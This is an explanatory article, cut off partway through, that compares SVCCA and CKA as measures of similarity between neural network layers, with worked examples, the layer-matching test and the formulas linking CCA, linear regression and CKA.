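# SVCCA and CKA compared: which similarity measure finds corresponding layers across neural networks

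## What does it mean for layers of two networks to correspond?

A neural network processes an input in stages called layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers for the next. SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) and CKA (centred kernel alignment) each compare what two layers compute for the same inputs and reduce the comparison to a single score. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues introduced the first method in *SVCCA* (2017). Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed the second in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), largely because they found the older methods poor at identifying which layer of one network corresponds to a given layer of another.

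Researchers match layers when they want to know whether two models work alike inside. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys the uses. Researchers have compared wide networks with narrow ones, and convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, with Transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The two models can also be the same network at different points in training. Raghu and colleagues compared every layer at successive points in training with every layer of the finished network, and found that layers near the input mostly reached their final form first. They then tried freezing the lower layers early, which saved computation.

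Matching layers can also help researchers apply an interpretation of one model to another. Working out by hand what a small part of a network does takes a lot of work. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) point out in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* that this work is far more useful if different models learn the same mechanisms, since an analysis of one model would then hold for others. With a reliable match between layers, researchers would at least know where to look first in the new model, though the match would not prove that the mechanism there is the same.

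### Activations as a table

Each neuron in a layer outputs one number, its activation, for a given input. Recording the activations of a layer's *p* neurons on *n* inputs gives a table with *n* rows and *p* columns, called the layer's representation matrix. In a language model, a row often stands for one token (a word or piece of a word) rather than a whole text. In a convolutional layer, each filter produces an activation at every position in the image, and researchers commonly treat each combination of filter and position as a separate column.

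Each row of the table holds the whole layer's response to one input, and each column holds one neuron's responses to the whole dataset. Raghu and colleagues use the columns, treating each neuron as a vector with *n* entries and a layer as the subspace that its neurons span, which contains every pattern of responses that a weighted sum of the neurons can produce. SVCCA works on that subspace. CKA starts from the rows. It measures how similar each pair of inputs is within each layer, then compares those similarities between layers.

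Before any comparison comes centring, which subtracts from each column its own mean. A neuron that outputs 100 for one image and 101 for another separates the two exactly as well as a neuron that outputs 0 and 1, and centring removes the constant that hides this. Take an invented layer of two neurons and four inputs:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1, centred | Neuron 2, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
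| a | 8 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| b | 2 | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| c | 6 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| d | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |

If we plot the four inputs as dots, with the centred activation of neuron 1 on the horizontal axis and that of neuron 2 on the vertical axis, they form a long, thin cloud. Inputs a and b lie far apart along the rising diagonal, where the two activations increase and decrease together, while c and d lie close to the centre on the falling diagonal, where one activation increases as the other decreases. These two diagonals are the cloud's principal components, which are directions in the space of activations, ranked by how much of the layer's variance lies along each.

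The singular value decomposition (SVD) is the standard calculation that finds them. It splits the centred matrix *X* into three factors,

$$X = U \Sigma V^{\top}.$$

The columns of *V* are the directions. The diagonal entries of Σ, the singular values, give the extent of the cloud along each direction, and the columns of *U* give the position of each input along it, rescaled to unit length. In the example, the singular values are 6 and 2. Their squares, 36 and 4, are proportional to the variance along each direction, so the rising diagonal accounts for 36/40, or 90%, of the variance and the falling one for 10%. The calculation is the same with hundreds of neurons, where the cloud has hundreds of axes. Dropping the short axes usually loses little of the variance, and SVCCA begins by doing this.

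### Why neuron 5 has no natural partner

Training starts from random weights, which the seed determines. Two networks that differ only in seed have the same architecture and training data, and usually perform about equally well. But column 5 of one network's table need not correspond to column 5 of the other's, because the numbering of neurons is arbitrary. If neurons 5 and 9 of a layer are swapped, together with the weights into and out of them, the network computes the same function, and training is no more likely to produce one order than the other.

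Networks trained from different seeds can differ in more than the order of their neurons, so renumbering the neurons may not make the networks match. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) compared four image classifiers that had different seeds and accuracies within 0.2 percentage points of one another. The study paired each neuron (in a convolutional layer, each filter) with the most strongly correlated neuron in the same layer of another network. Some neurons had near-perfect counterparts, but 17% of those in the first convolutional layer had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

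Language models also seem to have few neurons that match closely across networks. Gurnee and colleagues compared neurons across five GPT-2 models that differed in seed, using 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each other model, then subtracted the highest correlation found after randomly rotating that model's layer. They called a neuron universal if this difference averaged more than 0.5 across the other models. In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%; in the small one, about 4% did. Neurons with a single clear meaning probably match more closely than the rest. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) reports that the better a neuron isolates one underlying factor, the closer its best counterpart in another model tends to be. This held across all twelve ordered pairings of four image networks and, more weakly,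 in language models.

Matching small groups of neurons instead of single neurons is also not enough to establish whether two layers correspond. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) searched for sets of neurons in two networks that could stand in for each other, and found only a few small, simple matches.

Networks trained from different seeds share structure at the level of the layer. Li and colleagues could predict a first-layer neuron in one network from a weighted sum of, on average, 4.7 neurons in the other. They concluded that networks learn common low-dimensional subspaces, but that the individual neurons spanning them differ. Raghu and colleagues trained two small networks on a toy problem and plotted the most active neurons in the last hidden layer of each. The plots look quite different, but the best-aligned directions that SVCCA extracts from the same two layers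 are almost identical, apart from some flipped signs. Kornblith and colleagues show that the first two principal components of an intermediate layer in an image classifier arrange the test images in much the same way under two different seeds.

A useful measure therefore has to compare whole layers, and reordering the columns of either table must not change its score. This is an example of invariance. SVCCA and CKA both have this property, but they differ in which other changes to a layer leave their scores unchanged.

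### The matching test

A similarity measure is a function that takes two representation matrices and returns one number. Both matrices must have the same *n* inputs as rows, in the same order, but one layer may be wider than the other. To compare two networks, a researcher computes the score between each layer of network A and each layer of network B, then puts the scores in a table with A's layers down the side and B's along the top. Papers usually print this table as a heat map in which brighter squares mean higher scores. If the networks have the same architecture and their layers correspond in order, a bright diagonal should run from corner to corner.

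Judging a diagonal by eye is unreliable, and Kornblith and colleagues turned the idea into a test with a numerical result. They call it a sanity check. Its steps are these:

1. Train several networks of the same architecture from different seeds.
2. Run the same inputs through all of them and record a representation matrix for each layer.
3. For a pair of networks A and B, compute the similarity of every layer of A to every layer of B.
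4. In each row of the table, which belongs to one layer of A, pick the highest score.
5. Count the pick as correct if it falls on the layer at the same position in B.
6. Average over all layers and all pairs of networks.

The result is the matching accuracy. A small invented table, for two networks of three layers each, shows how the counting works:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | **0.90** | 0.60 | 0.30 |
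| A2 | 0.55 | 0.70 | **0.75** |
| A3 | 0.25 | 0.65 | **0.80** |

The highest score in the first row is 0.90, under B1, which is the correct match. In the second row it is 0.75, under B3, but the correct match is B2. In the third row it is under B3, which is correct. Two of the three matches are correct, so the matching accuracy is 67%.

Adding 0.1 to every score in the table would change no pick, so a measure does no better on this test by giving high scores throughout. Layer A2 missed its partner by 0.05, and a miss by 0.5 would count the same. Two layers of A can also pick the same layer of B, as A2 and A3 do here. The result can depend on the direction of matching. Reading down the columns to match B's layers to A's gives A1, A2 and A3, which are all correct. Kornblith and colleagues matched each network against each of the others, which covers both directions. For this table, the two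 directions together give five correct picks out of six, or 83%.

The baseline for matching accuracy is the accuracy of guessing at random in each row, which averages 1/*L* for a network with *L* layers. For the three-layer example, chance is 33%. The small convolutional network in the main test by Kornblith and colleagues has nine layers, excluding the final one that outputs the class scores, so chance is 11%. Their Transformers have twelve sublayers, so chance is about 8%. A measure that favours the same layer of B in every row also scores exactly at chance, because that layer is the right answer in one row. An accuracy well below chance therefore points to systematic errors rather than noise.

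### The assumption behind the test

This test is based on the assumption that each layer keeps its role when a network is trained from a new seed, so the fourth layer of one network should correspond to the fourth layer of another. In *ReSi*, a benchmark for similarity measures, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) classify the test as "grounding by design", in which the experimenter decides beforehand which representations should be alike. They add that such a test is only as valid as that decision, which needs a clear justification.

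Gurnee and colleagues found some evidence for this in GPT-2 models, where each neuron's best counterpart in the other models tended to lie at a similar depth. Li and colleagues compared neurons only within the same layer, so their results aren't evidence either way.

However, the same layer can arrange images differently in two copies of a network. *Individual differences among deep neural network models* (Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues, 2020) compared ten copies of an image classifier that differed only in seed. For each layer, it measured the distances between all pairs of 1,000 test images and calculated how much of the variation in those distances two copies shared. The copies agreed closely in the first layer, but the shared variance fell to 44% with depth. Most of the divergence came from how the layer arranged individual images within a category. When the paper compared only the average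 positions of the ten categories, the copies still shared 88% of the variance in the final layer, so changing the seed affects the arrangement of categories much less than the arrangement of images within them.

Mehrer and colleagues also observed that a late layer can resemble its neighbours in its own network more than it resembles the same layer in a copy trained from a different seed. This does not refute the assumption, because the matching test compares a layer only with the layers of the other network. But correct matches between late layers may be only slightly more similar than incorrect ones.

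*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) provides more direct evidence about roles, from language models. It tracked attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token across several seeds of a small model. The heads appeared at consistent times during training, but their positions in the network varied considerably. Heads within a layer are numbered as arbitrarily as neurons, so only variation between layers counts against the assumption of fixed roles. Still, it would be rash to assume that roles are fixed in every architecture.

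Matching accuracy can thus be low either because the measure misses a correspondence that exists or because the layers do not correspond. One measure alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but comparing several measures on the same networks can. If one measure matches nearly every layer, the layers do correspond, and the other measures' failures are evidence against those measures. Even then, the correspondence may not reflect learned roles. Two networks can be somewhat similar before any training, as *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* noted, presumably because their initial weights come from the same distribution. A layer's position in the architecture may also affect its activations independently of what it learns.

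## How does SVCCA score two layers?

SVCCA compares the subspaces that two layers span and ignores which neurons happen to span them. The calculation has three steps:

1. Apply the singular value decomposition to each centred representation matrix, and keep only the largest principal components, enough to carry 99% of the layer's variance.
2. Apply canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to the two reduced layers. This gives pairs of directions, one from each layer, and a correlation for each pair.
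3. Average the correlations.

The score lies between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means that every direction kept from the smaller layer has an exact counterpart in the other.

### Pairing up directions

Let *X* and *Y* be the representation matrices of two layers for the same *n* inputs. A vector of weights $w_X$, with one weight per column, turns *X* into a single list of *n* numbers, $Xw_X$, which is a weighted sum of the neurons' responses. CCA finds weights for both layers that make the two lists correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair of lists, a third, and so on. In the notation of Kornblith and colleagues, the *i*-th canonical correlation is

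$$\rho_i = \max_{w_X^i,\, w_Y^i} \operatorname{corr}(Xw_X^i,\; Yw_Y^i)$$

$$\text{subject to } Xw_X^i \perp Xw_X^j \;\text{ and }\; Yw_Y^i \perp Yw_Y^j \;\text{ for all } j < i.$$

The constraints require each new list to be uncorrelated with the earlier lists from the same layer. Without them, the second pair would repeat the first. The process stops when the smaller layer has no independent directions left, so a layer with 50 dimensions and one with 200 give 50 correlations, in descending order.

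The singular value decomposition already gives perpendicular, unit-length directions for each layer's subspace, which are the columns of $U_X$ and $U_Y$. The canonical correlations are the singular values of $U_X^{\top} U_Y$, so computing them doesn't require a step-by-step search.

That product leaves out $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$, the matrices that hold the extent of each layer along its directions. A direction that accounts for half of a layer's variance therefore counts exactly as much as one that accounts for a thousandth. For the same reason, CCA gives the same correlations after any invertible linear transformation of either layer. Raghu and colleagues wanted this property, but Kornblith and colleagues came to see it as a flaw.

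SVCCA has this property only in part. Kornblith and colleagues note that its score stays the same only if the transformation leaves the retained subspace unchanged. Stretching a minor direction can change that subspace by lifting the direction over the 99% threshold. The heat maps of Raghu and colleagues show a mild case. Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's activations, which should not affect CCA, and the normalised layers score almost 1 against the layers just before them. Raghu and colleagues attribute the small shortfall to a change in which directions make up the 99%.

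### From many correlations to one score

There are two usual ways to summarise the *k* canonical correlations, the mean correlation and the mean squared correlation:

$$\bar{\rho} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \rho_i \qquad\qquad R^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \rho_i^2.$$

Raghu and colleagues use the mean of the canonical correlations. The mean squared correlation has a more direct interpretation as the share of the smaller layer's variance that a linear fit from the other layer explains, after we rescale the smaller layer's directions to have equal variance.

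Whether the score averages the correlations or their squares can affect which layers match. Suppose a layer has two possible partners, and CCA gives correlations of 0.9 and 0.1 with the first, and 0.5 and 0.5 with the second. The mean correlation is 0.5 for both, but the mean squared correlation is 0.41 for the first and 0.25 for the second. Squaring favours a partner that matches a few directions very well over one that matches all of them moderately.

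### Why truncate first?

Raghu and colleagues justify the first step with a hypothetical case of three subspaces. A has 50 dimensions. B and C each have 200, of which 50 align perfectly with A. The other 150 are noise in B but useful signal in C. CCA finds 50 perfect correlations between A and each of the others, even though A captures all the useful signal in B and only part of it in C. Truncation distinguishes B from C if the noise is weak, because B shrinks to about 50 directions while C keeps its 200.

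The averaged score, however, is 1 for both pairs, with or without truncation, because A has only 50 dimensions and all 50 correlations equal 1. Truncation helps when both layers contain noise. Suppose we compare B with a similar layer that shares its 50 useful directions but has 150 noise directions of its own. Without truncation, the score is the mean of fifty 1s and 150 zeros, which is 0.25. With truncation, only the shared directions remain and the score is 1. Two layers like C that share 50 directions and differ in 150 useful ones score 0.25 either way, which seems right.

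Truncation also has a numerical purpose. Kornblith and colleagues point out that small disturbances in the data can change the result of CCA considerably when some of a layer's directions have far less variance than others. But the threshold is based only on variance, so it keeps high-variance noise and removes low-variance directions even if the network depends on them.

### 99% of what?

Raghu and colleagues set the threshold at 99% of the variance in their main text, but their appendix keeps the smallest number of directions whose singular values add up to 99% of the sum of all the singular values. Variance is proportional to the squares of the singular values, so the two rules are not equivalent. In the two-neuron example above, with singular values 6 and 2, the larger direction accounts for 90% of the variance but only 75% of the sum of the singular values.

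In a wide layer, the two rules can keep very different numbers of directions. For example, a layer might have ten directions with singular value 10 and a hundred with singular value 0.3. The ten large directions hold 99.1% of the sum of squares, so the rule based on squares keeps only those ten. They hold 77% of the plain sum, so the rule based on the plain sum keeps 106. If a second layer has the same structure and shares only the ten large directions, the mean correlation is 1 under the first rule and about 0.09 under the second. The plain sum never keeps fewer directions than the squares, so it retains at least as much of the noise that truncation is meant to remove. Kornblith and colleagues use the squares, since they define their SVCCA by the variance explained.

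The divisor is also ambiguous. Raghu and colleagues' formula divides the sum of the correlations by the size of the smaller layer, but they describe the score in the text as an average across the aligned directions. These agree only if "size" means the number of directions left after truncation, which is the divisor Kornblith and colleagues use. Dividing by the original number of neurons would give a low score to any layer that truncation had cut heavily, however well the remaining directions matched.

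### Convolutional layers

Raghu and colleagues put a convolutional layer's activations into a table in one of two ways. When comparing two versions of the same layer, they treat each position in the image as a separate example, so each filter has one column. When comparing different layers, they use the more common table, which has a column for each combination of filter and position, because the positions in one layer have no natural counterparts in the other.

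For a layer with 64 filters on a 32-by-32 grid, run on 10,000 images, the first method gives a table with 64 columns and over 10 million rows, and the second gives one with 65,536 columns and 10,000 rows. A matching test compares every layer with every other, so it normally needs the second kind of table, but CCA doesn't give meaningful scores when there are more columns than rows.

Tables with so many columns are also slow to process. Raghu and colleagues speed up the computation with the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites each filter's grid of activations as a sum of waves of different frequencies. The transform leaves the canonical correlations unchanged. If the dataset contains every shifted version of each image, and the convolutions wrap around at the edges, activations at different frequencies are uncorrelated. The covariance matrix then splits into small blocks, one per frequency,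 which a computer can process separately. In the example, 1,024 blocks of 64 by 64 replace one matrix of 65,536 by 65,536. Ordinary image sets do not contain every shift, but the paper's plots for one filter suggest that activations at different frequencies are still nearly uncorrelated.

### What Raghu and colleagues used it for

Most of the paper's experiments concern training and compression within a single architecture. Layers near the input settled first in a convolutional network and a residual network, whose shortcut connections carry a layer's input past it and add it to the output. Both networks learned to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Their very top layers were an exception to the pattern. A recurrent language model, which reads text one word at a time, also settled from the bottom up. The residual network's heat map also had stripes. The paper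 attributes them to the shortcuts, which make a layer resemble earlier ones, so some of the structure in such a map comes from the architecture.

Raghu and colleagues also tested how many directions a layer needs. They trained two convolutional networks from different seeds and applied SVCCA to the same layer in both. Without retraining, they then restricted the layer's output to the best-correlated directions and measured the network's accuracy. In a layer of 512 neurons, the first 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as the full layer. Keeping random neurons, or the most active ones, required many more dimensions to do as well. The directions also did not coincide with a few neurons, since keeping 100 neurons chosen for their importance to the top 20 directions gave lower accuracy than keeping those 20 directions.

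This is good evidence that the directions two seeds share are the ones the task depends on. It also casts doubt on the plain average, because if the network relies almost entirely on 25 directions, a mean over every direction that survives truncation may mostly reflect directions it hardly uses.

In the comparison closest to a matching test, reported in the appendix, Raghu and colleagues scored the layers of a trained convolutional network against those of a copy trained from another seed. The first and last layers looked similar and the middle layers less so, which they took as support for earlier findings by Li and colleagues. They did not calculate how often a layer's most similar counterpart was the one at the same position, and they did not propose SVCCA as a method for finding corresponding layers. They took the low scores to mean that the middle layers differed between the networks.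 The scores could equally mean that SVCCA misses a similarity that is there, as Kornblith and colleagues later argued.

### Weighting the correlations

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) addressed the problem with the plain average in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*. They compared layers during training with the same layers at the end, and found that many of the canonical correlations were still changing well after the network's accuracy had levelled off. They then took the 100 directions that had stabilised most by the middle of training and the 100 that had stabilised least. The first group stayed stable for the rest of training, while the second quickly became uncorrelated with its earlier state. They concluded that the unstable directions were probably noise, and that an average giving them equal weight would understate how similar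 two layers are.

Their alternative, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), replaces the mean with a weighted mean:

$$\rho_{\text{PW}} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j \left|\langle h_i, x_j \rangle\right|.$$

Here $h_i$ is the *i*-th canonical direction in the first layer, scaled to unit length, and $x_j$ is the column of responses for neuron *j*. The weight is large when many neurons vary strongly along $h_i$. If a layer has two directions with correlations of 1 and 0.2, and the first receives 90% of the weight, PWCCA gives 0.92, while the plain mean gives 0.6.

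Morcos and colleagues tested the weighting on artificial data in which two networks shared some dimensions of signal and differed in others that were noise. As the proportion of noise grew, the plain mean fell sharply, PWCCA stayed nearly constant, and SVCCA came in between. They also trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and five with randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. Both versions of CCA showed that the networks with correct labels were more alike in their later layers, but only PWCCA showed that these networks became more similar again in the last two. However, the published PWCCA scores for this comparison do not isolate the effect of the weights, because the calculation also discarded low-variance directions, as SVCCA does.

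Because the weights come from the first layer alone, exchanging the two layers can change the score. Kornblith and colleagues add the scores for the two orders together in their matching test. They also show that PWCCA is very close to ordinary linear regression. If we square both the correlations and the dot products in the weights, then for a first layer no wider than the second the formula becomes

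$$R^2_{\text{LR}} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha'_i \rho_i^2}{\sum_i \alpha'_i}, \qquad \alpha'_i = \sum_j \langle h_i, x_j \rangle^2,$$

which is the fraction of the first layer's variance that a linear fit from the second explains. PWCCA is thus roughly a measure of how well one layer predicts another. The absolute values in the original weights have one odd consequence, which squaring removes. Rotating the first layer's activations can change the PWCCA score, although it changes neither the subspace nor the canonical correlations.

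### The same name for different scores

Researchers still use SVCCA, but not always with the same formula. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Inside LLMs*, apply it to attention heads, the units with which a Transformer draws information from other words in a text. They keep the directions that explain 99% of the variance and apply CCA as usual, but in place of the mean they use

$$S = \sum_i \operatorname{atanh}(\rho_i) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \log\frac{1+\rho_i}{1-\rho_i}.$$

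This function, known as the Fisher transformation, rises steeply as a correlation approaches 1. It turns 0.5 into 0.55, 0.9 into 1.47 and 0.99 into 2.65. It is infinite at 1, so Huang and colleagues cap the correlations just below 1. The two possible partners considered earlier have the same mean correlation, but their transformed correlations add up to 1.57 (for 0.9 and 0.1) and 1.10 (for 0.5 and 0.5), so they no longer tie.

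The sum can exceed 1, and it grows with the number of directions. Ten correlations of 0.5 add up to 5 and twenty add up to 10, though the mean is 0.5 in both cases. In a matching test, such a score would tend to favour whichever layer had kept more directions. Huang and colleagues used it for a different purpose, to link similar heads in a graph modelled on maps of brain connectivity, and they do not claim that their measure is generally better than CKA.

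Kapil and Upla (2026), in *TGO-II*, track the SVCCA similarity between the layers of an image-classifying Transformer through training. They describe a projection onto the dominant singular directions followed by CCA, but give no threshold and no rule for combining the correlations. Anyone comparing their values with another paper's would have to check their public code for these details.

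## How does CKA score two layers, and why can it disagree with SVCCA?

For each layer, CKA compares every pair of inputs and records their similarities in a table with one row and one column per input. The score is high if inputs that are close together in one layer are also close together in the other. Both tables are the same size even if the layers differ in width, so CKA can compare them without pairing up individual neurons.

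### From dot products to a score

Linear CKA uses the dot product as its measure of similarity. It multiplies two inputs' activations neuron by neuron and adds up the results. In the invented two-neuron layer above, inputs a and b have centred activations (3, 3) and (−3, −3), so their dot product is −18. The full table of dot products is $XX^{\top}$:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 18 | −18 | 0 | 0 |
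| b | −18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| d | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

An entry is positive when two inputs lie in broadly the same direction from the centre of the cloud, negative when they lie on opposite sides, and zero when their directions are perpendicular.

Now take a second layer with a single neuron, whose centred activations for the same four inputs are 2, −2, 1 and −1. Its table, $YY^{\top}$, has 4 for a with itself, −4 for a with b, and so on. To compare the layers, we multiply each entry of one table by the entry in the same place in the other, then add up all sixteen products. The total is 296. Kornblith and colleagues start from an identity that gives the same total in another way:

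$$\langle \operatorname{vec}(XX^{\top}),\, \operatorname{vec}(YY^{\top}) \rangle = \operatorname{tr}(XX^{\top}YY^{\top}) = \lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2.$$

Here vec turns a table into one long list of its entries, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The left-hand side compares pairs of inputs, while the right-hand side compares pairs of neurons by taking the dot product of every column of *X* with every column of *Y*, squaring each one and adding them up. In the example, the dot products are 14 and 10, and 14² + 10² = 296. The right-hand side often takes much less computation. With 10,000 inputs and two layers of 500 neurons, each table on the left has 100 million entries, while $Y^{\top}X$ has 250,000.

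Dividing the total by $(n-1)^2$ turns the squared dot products into squared covariances between the neurons of the two layers. The result is the linear version of the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a score that statisticians devised to test whether two sets of variables are independent. Its general form is

$$\operatorname{HSIC}(K, L) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\operatorname{tr}(KHLH), \qquad H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}.$$

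*K* and *L* are the two tables of similarities, computed with the dot product or another suitable similarity function, called a kernel. The matrix *H* centres them. With some kernels, a true HSIC of zero implies that the two layers' responses are independent, but with the dot product it implies only that no neuron in one layer is linearly related to any neuron in the other.

HSIC depends on the overall size of the activations. Doubling every activation in one layer quadruples the linear score, so a layer with large activations could get a high score against almost any other. CKA removes this dependence by dividing by each layer's score with itself:

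$$\operatorname{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\operatorname{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{HSIC}(K,K)\,\operatorname{HSIC}(L,L)}}, \qquad \operatorname{CKA}_{\text{linear}} = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}.$$

For the example, this gives 296/(36.2 × 10), or 0.82. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes CKA as essentially measuring the angle between the two tables. If we treat each centred table as one long vector, CKA is the cosine of that angle. It equals 1 when one table is a positive multiple of the other. Kornblith and colleagues point out that linear CKA is equivalent to two older statistics, the RV coefficient and Tucker's congruence coefficient.

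As Klabunde and colleagues explain, a change to a layer that leaves its table of similarities unchanged cannot affect the score. Renumbering the neurons, rotating the cloud of inputs or reflecting it preserves every dot product, so none of these changes affects linear CKA. Because CKA divides by the self-scores, multiplying the whole layer by one number doesn't affect it either. Stretching a single neuron generally changes the score.

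SVCCA gives the same two layers a score of 1. The single neuron's activations are exactly five-sixths of neuron 1's minus one-sixth of neuron 2's, and SVCCA keeps both directions of the two-neuron layer at the 99% threshold. A linear combination of the directions it keeps therefore matches the single neuron exactly, which is enough for a score of 1 here.

### Distances instead of dot products

RBF CKA replaces the dot product with a Gaussian function of the distance between two inputs:

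$$k(x_i, x_j) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This similarity is 1 when two inputs produce identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ determines how quickly it falls. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs in the layer. Three of the fractions they tried give these similarities:

| σ as a fraction of the median distance | Two inputs at half the median distance | Two inputs at the median distance |
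|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.000004 |
| 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.46 |

At 0.2, the score depends almost entirely on which inputs are close neighbours, while at 0.8 more distant pairs also contribute. As σ grows much larger than all the distances, the Gaussian becomes nearly linear in squared distance. After centring, the table is then almost proportional to the table of dot products, so RBF CKA approaches linear CKA.

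Setting the bandwidth to a fraction of the median distance also keeps CKA invariant to overall scale. If every activation doubles, the distances and the bandwidth double too, so the similarities stay the same. With a fixed bandwidth, the similarities would shrink. Kornblith and colleagues found that linear and RBF CKA gave similar results in most of their experiments, so they mainly used linear CKA.

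### The shared formula

CKA starts from inputs and CCA from directions, but Kornblith and colleagues show that both scores combine the same quantities. For the *i*-th principal component of *X*, let $u_X^i$ be the matching column of $U_X$, which holds the inputs' positions, and let $\lambda_X^i$ be the squared singular value, which is proportional to the variance. The squared dot product $\langle u_X^i, u_Y^j\rangle^2$ is the overlap between two components, one from each layer. It is 1 if they order and space the inputs identically, apart from sign and scale, and 0 if they are uncorrelated. If *X* is the narrower layer, with $p_1$ components to the other's $p_2$, then

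$$R^2_{\text{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p_1}\sum_{i=1}^{p_1}\sum_{j=1}^{p_2} \langle u_X^i, u_Y^j\rangle^2,$$

$$\operatorname{CKA}_{\text{linear}} = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \lambda_X^i\,\lambda_Y^j\,\langle u_X^i, u_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_X^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_Y^j)^2}}.$$

CCA, summarised by its mean squared correlation, counts every overlap equally, while linear CKA multiplies each overlap by the variance of both components. In the four-input example, the single neuron has an overlap of 0.8 with the rising diagonal and 0.2 with the falling one. CCA adds these to get 1. The neuron's own variance is the same in both terms, so CKA weights the first overlap by 36 and the second by 4, which gives 0.82 after normalisation. If the neuron followed only the rising diagonal, CKA would be 0.99 and CCA would still be 1.

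Linear CKA and CCA are also related through whitening, which rescales a layer so that all its components have equal variance. If both layers are whitened, their linear CKA equals the mean squared CCA correlation, apart from a factor that depends only on the two widths.

Linear regression lies between CCA and CKA. We can fit every neuron of *X* as a weighted sum of the neurons of *Y*, and use the fraction of *X*'s variance that the fit explains as a score:

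$$R^2_{\text{LR}} = \frac{\lVert Q_Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2} = \frac{\sum_i\sum_j \lambda_X^i\,\langle u_X^i,u_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sum_i \lambda_X^i},$$

where the columns of $Q_Y$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the same subspace as *Y*. This score weights each overlap by the variance of the layer being predicted and ignores the variance of the predictor, so it depends on which layer plays which part. The single neuron explains 74% of the variance of the two-neuron layer, while the two-neuron layer explains all of the single neuron's variance.

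The measures thus differ mainly in the weight they give to the overlap between component *i* of *X* and component *j* of *Y*:

| Measure | Weight on each overlap |
|---|---|
| CCA (mean squared correlation) | 1 |
| SVCCA (mean squared correlation) | 1 if both components survive truncation, otherwise 0 |
| Linear regression of *X* on *Y* | $\lambda_X^i$ |
| Linear CKA | $\lambda_X^i\,\lambda_Y^j$ |

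SVCCA and PWCCA also reduce the influence of small components, but Kornblith and colleagues prefer CKA's weighting because it treats the two layers symmetrically and needs no matrix decomposition. CKA reduces their influence sharply because it weights each pair of directions, one from each layer, by the product of their variances. In the two-neuron layer, the falling diagonal holds 10% of the variance. If a second layer had the same variances but shared only this direction, the CKA would be 16/1312, or about 0.01.

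### Two directions, one of them shared

A small example shows how far the scores can diverge. Two layers each have two principal components, with variances 100 and 1. In case A, the layers share only the large component, meaning that the two large components are identical and the two small ones are uncorrelated with each other and with the large ones. In case B, they share only the small component.

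| Measure | Case A: only the large component is shared | Case B: only the small component is shared |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SVCCA, 99% of variance | 1 | 0 |
| SVCCA, 99.5% of variance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SVCCA, 99% of summed singular values | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Linear regression | 100/101 ≈ 0.99 | 1/101 ≈ 0.01 |
| Linear CKA | 10000/10001 ≈ 0.9999 | 1/10001 ≈ 0.0001 |

The canonical correlations are 1 and 0 in both cases, so CCA gives 0.5 whether it averages the correlations or their squares. CKA weights the shared component by 100 × 100 in case A and by 1 × 1 in case B, and divides by 100² + 1² in both.

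SVCCA's score depends on the variance threshold. The large component accounts for 99.01% of the variance, so a 99% threshold discards the small one and leaves each layer with a single direction. These directions are identical in case A and uncorrelated in case B. A 99.5% threshold keeps both directions, which makes SVCCA the same as ordinary CCA. Both directions are also kept if the threshold applies to the sum of the singular values, as Raghu and colleagues do in their appendix, because the singular values are in the ratio 10 to 1 and the larger is only 91% of the sum.

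The 99% result is also fragile. If the variance of the small component rises from 1 to 1.02, the large component's share of the variance falls just below 99%, and SVCCA's scores change from 1 and 0 to 0.5 and 0.5, while linear CKA barely changes. Real layers have many more components, so one crossing the threshold usually matters less, but researchers should still expect some jumps of this kind when comparing SVCCA scores near a threshold.

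### A scale that runs from CCA to CKA

It is possible to choose a weighting between the two extremes. Canonical ridge is a version of CCA that penalises large weights on the neurons, with a penalty of strength κ for each layer. Kornblith and colleagues show that its squared scores add up to

$$\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\lambda_X^i}{\lambda_X^i+\kappa_X}\cdot\frac{\lambda_Y^j}{\lambda_Y^j+\kappa_Y}\,\langle u_X^i,u_Y^j\rangle^2.$$

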